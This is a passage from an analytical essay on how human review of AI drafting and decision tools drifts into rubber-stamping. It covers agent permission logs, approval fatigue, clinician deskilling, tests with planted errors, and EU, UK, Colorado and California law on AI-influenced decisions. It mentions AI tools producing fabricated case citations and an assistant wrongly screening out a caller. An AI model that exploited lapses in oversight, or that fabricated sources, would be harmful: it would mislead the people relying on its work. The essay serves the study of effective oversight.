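The department's allocation table lists who should make each choice. Six months later, the same officer may still be approving the same kind of memo while the tool makes choices assigned to the officer. The causes are usually ordinary, and none looks like a decision to hand those choices over.

### How a drafting tool becomes a deciding tool

Growing volume is the simplest cause. Suppose the officer sets aside three hours a month to review the tool's drafts. With four drafts, each gets 45 minutes. Other teams notice how quickly the drafts arrive and ask for their own, and by autumn there are 36 a month, which leaves five minutes for each. Reading a two-page draft takes about four minutes, so the officer has about one minute left for the folder.

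People also supervise an AI less closely when it produces good results. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) describes how people instruct an AI closely while they work out what they want, then delegate the task once they can describe it well. Delegating frees their time, but they no longer see how the AI produces its output and may start to accept whatever it returns. Weiss advises them to keep reviewing at least a sample of the output.

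Defaults that people accept become unwritten rules. The officer leaves the operator's passenger count in one memo because it seems fine, and the tool uses that memo as a model for the next. By the fifth memo, a new colleague will assume the department has a policy of using the operator's count.

A software update can suddenly change the division of work between a user and an AI. A new model may rank options where the old one only listed them. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software in which AI agents may, with permission, rearrange the workflow while it runs. Suppliers also change default settings. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check, instead of the user, the default reviewer of its coding agent's actions on several plans. Customers who had already chosen a different setting kept it, but the division of work changed for those who had never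 considered the setting.

### What usage logs show

Most of the evidence on drift comes from software developers, who adopted agents early and whose tools keep detailed logs. Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or modified a file, though users could turn these requests off.

They did so more often as they gained experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the agent's next stop.)

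Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may be because someone who approves each step can refuse at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Not all interruptions are corrections. In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

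Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The difference between the two rates doesn't prove that users review plans more carefully than commands, because most commands are probably safe and plans may be wrong more often.

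Anthropic therefore ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving the command did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

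Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers had no code of their own to protect, so developers guarding their own work might do better. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, unless the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt were hastier from the start. Security researchers call this kind of decline *approval fatigue*.

Developers describe this shift too. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About a third of those surveyed said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and shipping the code unread once it worked. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, since the user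 may have given them only out of tiredness or to meet a deadline.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The survey can't show why, but differences in how much people used agents didn't account for the gap.

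Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the file contains. The collection includes only failures, so it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

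### What the logs leave out

A log records that someone clicked "approve", but not why. The time they took doesn't reliably show how much thought they gave the decision, since they may approve in two seconds because they have already spent an hour thinking about it, or take ten minutes because they were on an unrelated phone call.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure more directly who exercises judgment. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in the transcripts of about 400,000 sessions and attribute each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

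The analysts in Anthropic's trial might have produced similar numbers, even though the agent's leanings largely determined their estimates, so this division of labour may be less sensible than it sounds. A transcript can show which option a user named, but it takes a randomised test such as the flip rate to show whether the user would have named the other one if the agent had argued for it.

### Losing the skill to check

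Even a reviewer with plenty of time may gradually become worse at reviewing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched is out of practice when that happens. The situation is also likely to be unusual and to require more skill than the routine work did.

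Bainbridge saw that the first operators of an automated plant could rely on skills from years of running it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice.

Colonoscopy has become the main test case for AI because doctors can count what they find. The AI marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied examinations done without AI at Polish centres, before and after those centres began using AI for other patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after.

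The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed between them. Budzyń and two co-authors later described it as hypothesis-generating. A Norwegian trial then followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, measuring the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*).

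| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The AI had helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but afterwards they neither kept the gain nor fell below their starting point.

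The two studies conflict less than they seem. The Polish doctors' unaided results fell while they were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Perhaps doctors who are used to waiting for a mark on the screen search less actively, then return to searching once the marks are permanently gone. The Polish situation is more relevant to most offices because they keep the tool.

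The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study, suggests that trainees who learn with AI do better later.

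All of this evidence concerns spotting things on a screen. Nobody has run a comparable trial on choosing between two sources or deciding which risk to mention, where a loss of skill would also be harder to see. Bainbridge's mechanism could apply there, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Five signs to track

A department can't see drift directly, but it can watch for changes that tend to come with it.

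| Sign | How to measure it | Worrying change | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time per item | Median minutes from opening to approval, and the share of items approved faster than anyone could read them | 45 minutes becomes 5 | The officer checked the evidence before opening the draft |
| Override rate | Share of the tool's choices that the officer changes | It falls towards zero | The tool has improved |
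| Edits that change substance | A colleague sorts 20 edits into wording and substance | Only the wording changes | The officer gives better instructions |
| Questions asked | Queries to colleagues, sources or the tool before approval | Nobody rings the operator any more | The last answer still holds |
| Ability to explain a past choice | Someone picks a month-old memo and asks what the alternative was and why the officer rejected it | The officer can't name an alternative | Ordinary forgetting |

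The department should record a baseline in the first weeks and write down what change will trigger a closer look, before anyone has a reason to explain the change away. It should also record the dates of model updates and new settings, because a sudden jump on one of those dates was probably caused by the update or setting.

The signs are easier to interpret together. An officer whose review time falls while questions and substantive edits hold steady has probably become more efficient. If all three fall after the number of memos doubles, the officer probably doesn't have enough time to review them carefully.

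With the last sign, a failure is more informative than a success, because people can come up with good reasons afterwards. An officer who can't say that a street survey existed almost certainly didn't choose between the two counts.

Small numbers also cause false alarms. If the officer overrides 2% of choices on average, a month with 50 choices has a 36% chance of containing no overrides (0.98⁵⁰). Quarterly figures are safer for rare events.

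### What a 2% override rate can mean

Managers tend to like the override rate because software can count it automatically. It is also the easiest of the five signs to misread. If reviewers never change a correct answer, then:

override rate = share of answers that are wrong × share of errors caught

Many combinations give the same result. Here are two of them for 1,000 answers.

| | Tool wrong in 2% of cases, reviewer catches everything | Tool wrong in 20% of cases, reviewer catches a tenth |
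|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 200 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 180 |

An override rate of 2% could mean an excellent tool with an excellent reviewer or a poor tool with almost no review, and a manager who sees only that figure can't tell which. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because the tool may be improving or the reviewer may be tiring. A minimum rate would make matters worse, since staff could meet it by changing things that were fine.

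The formula doesn't apply to judgment calls, because there may be no error to catch. For these calls, an override rate shows only how often the officer openly preferred something else.

### Planting errors

To tell the two cases apart, the department has to know how many errors the reviewer had a chance to catch. It can find out by planting some errors itself. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags.

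Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in drafts over three months and the officers find 12. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. If the override rate is 2%, the tool's true error rate is about 2% ÷ 0.60, or 3.3%, so about 1.3% of answers go out with an undetected error. Across the confidence interval, that last figure ranges from 0.5% to 3.6%, before allowing for uncertainty in the override rate.

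Twenty planted errors are enough to distinguish good review from almost none, but not to show that the share of errors caught has fallen from 60% to 50%. Narrowing the margin of error to about 10 percentage points either way takes more than 90 planted errors. The department also needs to count false alarms, because an officer who flags every sentence will find all 20 errors.

The kinds of error the officers catch matter as much as the number. Twelve out of 20 could mean that they caught all eight wrong totals but only four of twelve omissions. The overall score would hide that they are checking sums and little else. A useful set of errors includes a wrong figure, a citation that doesn't support its claim, an outdated source and a missing fact such as the driver shortage.

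Officers will probably catch more errors in the test than in ordinary work, because people who know that tests are under way look harder, and errors invented by a colleague may be easier to spot than the tool's own. If officers still miss most of the invented errors, the department has a serious problem.

Planted errors must never reach the director or the public, so it is safest to use closed cases or copies. If the department tests live drafts, someone other than the reviewer keeps the clean originals and a numbered list of the errors. The software blocks each draft from being sent until that person has restored it. At the end, the number of errors removed must match the number planted, and any errors the tool copied into notes or later drafts must be removed too. Urgent cases and anything that could affect a patient's treatment should stay out of live tests.

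As with a flip-rate test, staff should know beforehand that tests will happen and what the department records, and managers should see only group results. The officer gets the answer soon after each test, while they still remember the draft well enough to learn from it. Managers should see review times only for the group, too. If five-minute reviews count against people, they will leave the memo open over lunch, and the recorded times will no longer be a useful sign. Managers should look at the workload before they question anyone's diligence. An officer with three hours for 36 memos can't review them properly, however conscientious they are.

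### What to do when a sign trips

When the department notices a worrying sign, it should check a few recent items before making any reforms. If the division of work has shifted, the department has three main responses and can use different ones for different choices.

It is better to remove approvals that software can handle and keep the ones that concern a real choice. Adding another approval is often a mistake, because people pay less attention to each prompt when there are more of them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the automated check handle all of his own coding but goes back to reviewing each item when the agent comments on a colleague's code. The officer could likewise stop approving every file the tool opens, and instead choose between the two passenger counts before the tool writes anything. The prompt should read "operator or survey?"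 with neither option preselected, because an "approve" button would only let the officer accept a choice the tool had already made.

Better-placed checkpoints don't guarantee better decisions. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Writing rules in advance stopped less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred. After changing its checkpoints, the department should therefore plant errors again to see whether reviewers catch a larger share of them.

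**Periods of unaided work.** *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter on the Polish study, recommends scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The letter accepts that people may practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, provided the organisation preserves the skills it needs when the tool fails or misleads. Some developers already choose to work without an agent at times. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% said they did so when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

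The officer could write one memo in ten from the folder alone, and a colleague could compare it with earlier unaided memos without knowing which is which. Nobody has established how much practice is enough. Where working without AI would give a patient or client worse service, practice should use simulations or closed cases.

**Formally reassigning the choice to the AI.** Sometimes the reviewer no longer adds anything and the work is fine. If the tool has passed its test on typed consultation responses and officers never change how it sorts them, their approval is a formality that takes time and gives the false impression that someone is checking. The department can then hand the choice over openly, in stages if a mistake would matter. It should record who agreed to this and on what evidence, which sample a person will still read, and what would return the choice to officers.

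Drift alone doesn't justify reassigning a choice. The officers may also have stopped questioning the tool's recommendation to extend a trial, but no error rate can show that the tool should decide whether to extend one. If the department has only three hours a month for review, it can fully review four memos at 45 minutes each. It can send out the other 32 as tables of evidence with no recommendation, so that recipients know the choice is still open.

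## When the law treats an AI output as a decision

A department can decide how closely to review a memo about night buses. It has less freedom when a tool's output concerns a particular person, such as a job applicant, because that person may have a legal right to an explanation or a human review. Many of these rights depend on whether an automated system made the decision or influenced it enough. A person's signature doesn't settle that question, and legislators and judges have given different answers to it.

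Suppose a hospital group is hiring a payroll clerk and 200 people apply. Software compares each application with the job description and gives it a match score from 0 to 100. The recruiter could use the scores in three ways:

- *Score only.* The recruiter invites the ten applicants with the highest scores and doesn't open any files.
- *Full review.* The recruiter reads every application and work sample, sees the score beside each one, and invites the ten who seem best.
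- *Automatic rejection.* The software rejects everyone who scores below 60, and the recruiter sees only the rest.

The recruiter signs the same shortlist form each time.

### How a credit score became a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person must still have safeguards, which normally include the rights to have a human step in and to contest the result.

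Almost any organisation can have an employee approve an AI output and then argue that the decision was not "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to a person known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and it argued that the lenders made the decisions.

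The judges worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. *There must be a decision.* They read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating whether somebody is likely to repay.
2. *It must be solely automated.* SCHUFA's score was the product of profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
3. *It must affect the person significantly.* The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse in almost all cases.

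They concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender takes the final step.

The court's main reason was that the opposite answer would leave a gap in legal protection. If the court had treated SCHUFA as only preparing the decision, OQ couldn't have used the GDPR's right to learn the logic behind automated decisions to make SCHUFA explain the score. The lender couldn't have explained it either, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

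The judges did not say what percentage counts as "strongly". The German court's finding also measures agreement between score and outcome, so it has the usual weakness that lenders might have refused some of those people anyway. A court can act on such a pattern without knowing what the lender would have done in each case.

European data protection authorities apply a similar idea to organisations that run their own tools. Under their joint guidelines, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

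The score-only recruiter is therefore probably taking an automated decision. If an outside supplier produces the score, the supplier may be taking one too. The full review probably falls outside Article 22, although a court might disagree if the invitations matched the scores almost every time. Automatic rejection is the clearest case, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

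### Preparatory tasks under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems by their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it performs one of four kinds of task and poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision.

| Kind of task | Example from the Act's preamble |
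|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents or finding duplicates |
| Improving work that a person has finished | Polishing the language of a draft |
| Detecting departures from earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it | Flagging grades that don't fit a teacher's usual pattern |
| Preparing for an assessment | Indexing, searching or translating files |

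January's grammar check on the bus memo was the second kind of task. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The recruiting software does this when it evaluates applicants from their personal data to produce a match score, so it is high-risk in all three versions of the example, however carefully the recruiter reads the files.

Summaries are harder to classify. A tool that summarises applications without evaluating applicants appears to do preparatory work, but if it leaves out the one qualification that would have got someone an interview, it has influenced the outcome, and the supplier may not be able to rely on the exemption. The supplier is the first to assess whether the exemption applies and must document that assessment.

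Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer could meet all of these requirements and still have a recruiter who never disagrees with the score.

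These duties were due to apply to recruitment software from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed to postpone the duties until 2 December 2027. Employers should check the current text of the Act before relying on either date. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018 and doesn't depend on the AI Act.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

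The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions have applied since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

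Parliament also relaxed the rules for decisions that carry that label. An organisation may now take significant decisions automatically in most cases, if it tells people about them and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

The Act leaves "meaningful" to be decided case by case, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been rewriting its guidance for the new law. Its earlier guidance, written for the old Article 22, is still a useful indication. Under it, reviewers have to weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available information, and be able to go against the recommendation. Routinely applying the tool's output doesn't count, and neither does entering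 the data, since the person who uploads 200 applications takes no part in judging them.

In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system recorded that an employee was often late, and a manager reviewed the records and issued a warning. The ICO counts the warning as the manager's decision, even though all of the evidence came from a machine.

A clocking-in record is easier to review than a match score. The manager can see the times and ask the employee about them, but a recruiter can't tell from "72 out of 100" what the software detected or missed. The recruiter can only review the score meaningfully by going back to the application, so the score-only version would probably fail the UK test. SCHUFA doesn't bind British courts, but they may still take it into account.

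### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's legislature set a lower threshold in *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026. Under the law, an output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. The law applies even if a person makes the final choice. It covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Health providers covered by federal privacy law are exempt for most care decisions but not for hiring, so the law would cover the payroll clerk's case.

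Influence is still hard to prove, since nobody can observe what the recruiter would have done without the score. Colorado's Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that address this with a presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the text. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the law presumes that the output materially influenced the result.

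The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about whoever made the choice. Relevant evidence includes:

- an independent review of substantial information other than the AI output
- enough time to carry out that review
- the authority and expertise to do so
- a decision that went against the output

In one of the rules' examples, which is close to the full review, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees the AI's scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but records of the review would probably rebut it. A manager who just hires the first name on a ranked list has no evidence to rebut it. A recruiter who writes down a view of each applicant before opening the scores would have particularly good evidence against the presumption.

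In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a US Chamber of Commerce submission, Crenshaw (2026) objects that a presumption of this kind confuses correlation with causation. The October draft applied the presumption when the output matched the outcome, so it covered trained reviewers who had reached the same conclusion independently. Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. The adopted wording that Staney quotes drops the reference to agreement and depends instead on whether the employer saw the output, so it also covers reviewers who disagreed with the tool.

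A presumption is still a reasonable way to allocate the burden of proof, because the employer can keep records of its review and a rejected applicant can't. The consequences of failing to rebut the presumption are also limited. The employer owes the applicant information and a chance of review, but this doesn't mean that anybody discriminated.

The last item on the list of evidence is more worrying because an employer could manufacture it by having recruiters overrule the tool now and then. Anyone checking the employer's records should therefore look at the reasons for each override.

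The tech industry group CCIA (2026) wanted the opposite presumption, that general-purpose AI tools are exempt whenever a person keeps "full decision authority". If that means only formal authority, the exemption would cover a tool used by a recruiter who is free to reject its top-scoring candidate but never has.

### What a rejected applicant can ask for

Colorado applicants gain their main rights after an adverse result. According to Staney, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it, and 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, without using AI.

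The Colorado General Assembly calls this later review *meaningful human review* and defines it as review by a trained person who can change the decision, considers the available primary evidence, understands the main factors behind the output, and "does not default to the system output". The employer has to offer it only to the extent that is commercially reasonable.

The statute applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. By early December 2026 the adopted rules were not yet final, and enforcement was on hold. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, attributes the hold to a lawsuit that the AI company xAI filed in April against the law's predecessor. Staney reports that the hold lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the Attorney General can enforce the statute, and must usually first give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation.

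The statute also exempts tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. A tool loses this exemption if it adds a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The distinction is easy to apply but depends more on an output's form than on its effect. A summary that omits an applicant's five years in payroll could lead to their rejection just as a low score could, and it would be harder to show that the summary contained an inference.

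### California's two sets of rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, set a higher threshold than Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only if a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool escapes them if the reviewer:

- knows how to interpret the output
- analyses both the output and any other relevant information
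- has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis

A match score that gets full review therefore falls outside the California regulations, while Colorado would presume that the same score influenced the choice. The California regulations also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. Applicants to covered businesses may have a right to opt out of the automated process or to appeal to a person, except with some hiring tools that assess ability and don't discriminate.

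California has a separate law on discipline and dismissal, SB 947. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes its two main rules. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer is unable to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

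The worker receives a written notice afterwards and can ask for a description of the data. The law caps penalties at $500 per violation, and workers can't sue under it themselves.

Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore shows why the law goes beyond banning sole reliance. About 300 of the site's roughly 2,500 full-time workers lost their jobs for inefficiency in about a year. In a 2018 letter, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's productivity system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". The company later denied that anyone lost their job automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. Both accounts could be accurate if supervisors had the power to intervene but seldom used it.

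Corroboration helps more when it comes from a source the system did not use. Suppose a system calculates from a scanner log that a worker was idle for two hours. A reviewer who opens the log will find the same two hours without a scan, but asking the supervisor might reveal that the scanner was broken. Confirming an output also does not settle whether dismissal is fair. A reviewer could confirm that a worker was slow without considering that the worker had just returned from surgery.

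### The recruiter under each law

The table applies the tests to the payroll job, assuming each law covers the employer and the applicant. The entries are likely results, because courts have not yet applied most of these tests to a match score.

| Law and its status in December 2026 | Score only | Full review | Automatic rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22: in force | Probably an automated decision, because the recruiter draws strongly on the score | Probably a human decision | Automated decision |
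| EU AI Act: high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 | High-risk system, because it profiles applicants | High-risk system | High-risk system |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act: in force | Probably automated, so the applicant gets safeguards | Meaningful human involvement | Automated, with the same safeguards |
| Colorado SB 26-189: from January 2027, enforcement on hold | Materially influenced, with nothing to rebut it | Presumed influenced, but records could rebut this | Materially influenced, if the software produced the score itself |
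| California privacy regulations: from January 2027 | Covered, because the recruiter analysed nothing else | Not covered | Covered |
| California SB 947: from July 2027 | Doesn't apply to hiring | Doesn't apply to hiring | Doesn't apply to hiring |

A decision made after the same full review can therefore count as human in London, be presumed to be influenced by AI in Denver and count as use of a high-risk system in Berlin. An employer that recruits in all three places would do best to keep the records that Colorado's rules call for, since they would also be good evidence under the other tests.

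### People rejected before anyone sees the file

Automatic rejection receives the least attention in practice because it leaves reviewers little to notice. In *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, an article from a New Zealand consultancy, Strydom (2026) points out that a manager who signs a shortlist never sees the names missing from it. A person may have carefully assessed everyone on the list and none of the other applicants. A person can therefore have decided some applications for a job while the AI decided the rest.

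Strydom gives the example of an AI assistant that screens calls to a law firm. New Zealand employees usually have 90 days to raise a personal grievance. Somebody who lost their job 80 days ago rings the firm, the assistant decides that they don't meet its criteria, and no lawyer hears about the call. The firm regarded the screening as administration, but ten days later the caller has probably lost the chance to bring a claim.

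The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft of the state's rules, contained a comparable case. An employer uses AI to select 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the other 77 are entitled to a notice. Under the draft, their rejection was an outcome that needed explaining, even though the employer hadn't yet hired anybody.

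People set some cut-offs themselves. If the hospital requires a payroll qualification and software removes applicants who lack one, the hospital made the important choice when it set the requirement. According to Crenshaw, the October draft accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as evidence against material influence. A minimum match score of 60 is different because, although the hospital chose the number, the software determined who reached it by weighing factors the hospital may not know about.

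The obvious safeguard is to have a recruiter read the rejected files. If the software rejects 150 of the 200 applicants, reading those 150 files at three minutes each would take seven and a half hours. This quickly becomes impractical for larger employers. The employment law firm Littler makes this point about AI that ranks thousands of online applicants for a few positions.

Strydom recommends auditing a sample of decisions, weighted towards rejections, because a lawyer or recruiter can still correct a wrong acceptance. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are rejected and a recruiter reads a random 100 of those files. Even if all 100 rejections were right, up to 25 of the 900 could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. A sample can show that the tool needs fixing, but it doesn't give the other 800 people a human decision. They still need a way to find out that software rejected them and to ask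 a person to review the decision.

### Do duties to review legitimise weak checks?

Critics of these laws worry that people required to take part in a decision will mostly just sign off on it. SmarterArticles cites two researchers who made versions of this argument in 2019. Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people only rubber-stamp the output, and warned that their involvement can exempt a decision from rules written for fully automated ones. Madeleine Clare Elish called the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. When the system fails, the nearest employee takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

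Ben Green went further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Green argued that people generally can't do the checking such policies require, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. The experiments on people who receive wrong advice support the first claim. The second is harder to test, because it depends on what governments would have done without the promise.

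The tests of meaningful involvement cover a reviewer's authority, competence and evidence, which a court can investigate, but a reviewer can have all three and still follow the tool. The analysts in Anthropic's trial understood the output, worked with the data themselves and were free to disagree. If their task had concerned a person, they would probably have passed California's test, even though they usually chose the option the agent favoured.

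Defenders can reply that removing the duty wouldn't make anyone check more carefully and would leave the rejected applicant with no one who has to listen. Newer laws also require more than a signature. Under Colorado's rules, the employer must produce evidence of its review, and SB 947 prohibits an employer from using an output that nobody can corroborate. Colorado's statute also divides blame for unlawful discrimination between the tool's developer and the organisation that used it, according to their relative fault, and neither can avoid its obligations by blaming the AI.

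Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it. That is compatible with a duty to review. An employer could plant errors in closed applications and measure how many its recruiters catch, and a regulator could ask for the result. None of the tests in the table requires such evidence, which is probably their most important weakness.

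The reply is strongest for reviews that an applicant requests, because the applicant can add information that neither the software nor the first recruiter had. Suppose a two-year employment gap lowered the match score, and the applicant spent those years running the payroll of a family business but didn't mention it in the application. Even a careful reader of the file would have missed it. The applicant will know to mention it only if the employer explains that the gap lowered the score. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's rules, therefore asks for decision-specific reasons, along with records of what the human reviewer actually considered.

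## Signing for work that an AI has shaped

The night-bus memo isn't a decision about a particular person, so the laws on automated decisions give nobody a right to an explanation. The director and the council have to rely on the person who signed it.

### What a signature promises

Readers usually take a signature on a paper, report, judgment or medical note to mean that the signer made the important choices, understands them and will answer for them. They don't assume the signer wrote every sentence. Law clerks draft opinions for judges, and scribes type notes for doctors.

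People who do the work themselves tend to keep or break these three promises together, because most people come to understand a choice by making it. Someone who uses an AI tool can break any one of them while keeping the other two.

| What fails | Example | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Making the choice | The tool picks the operator's passenger count. The officer studies both counts afterwards and finds good reasons for the operator's | The officer understands the choice and will answer for it |
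| Understanding it | The officer tells the tool to adjust the count for bad weather but can't explain how it did so | The officer chose the adjustment and will answer for it |
| Answering for it | A consultant makes every choice and understands it, but leaves before anyone asks questions | The consultant made and understood the choices |

A signer who didn't make the choices is the hardest to spot, because they may answer every question about the work correctly.

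Medical notes mix facts with judgment, so a doctor may keep the promise for only half of a sentence. Suppose an AI scribe writes "chest pain, probably muscular". The patient reported the pain, but "probably muscular" is a diagnosis. The doctor made that diagnosis if they said it during the visit, but may only have agreed to it if they first saw it in the draft.

### Two orders that federal judges withdrew

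In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Staff had used AI tools on both.

Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, attributed to the law four phrases that aren't in it, and cited declarations from four people who don't appear in the record. The corrected order still cited a case that doesn't exist. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to compile information from the case file, and that an early draft was posted to the public docket without the usual reviews.

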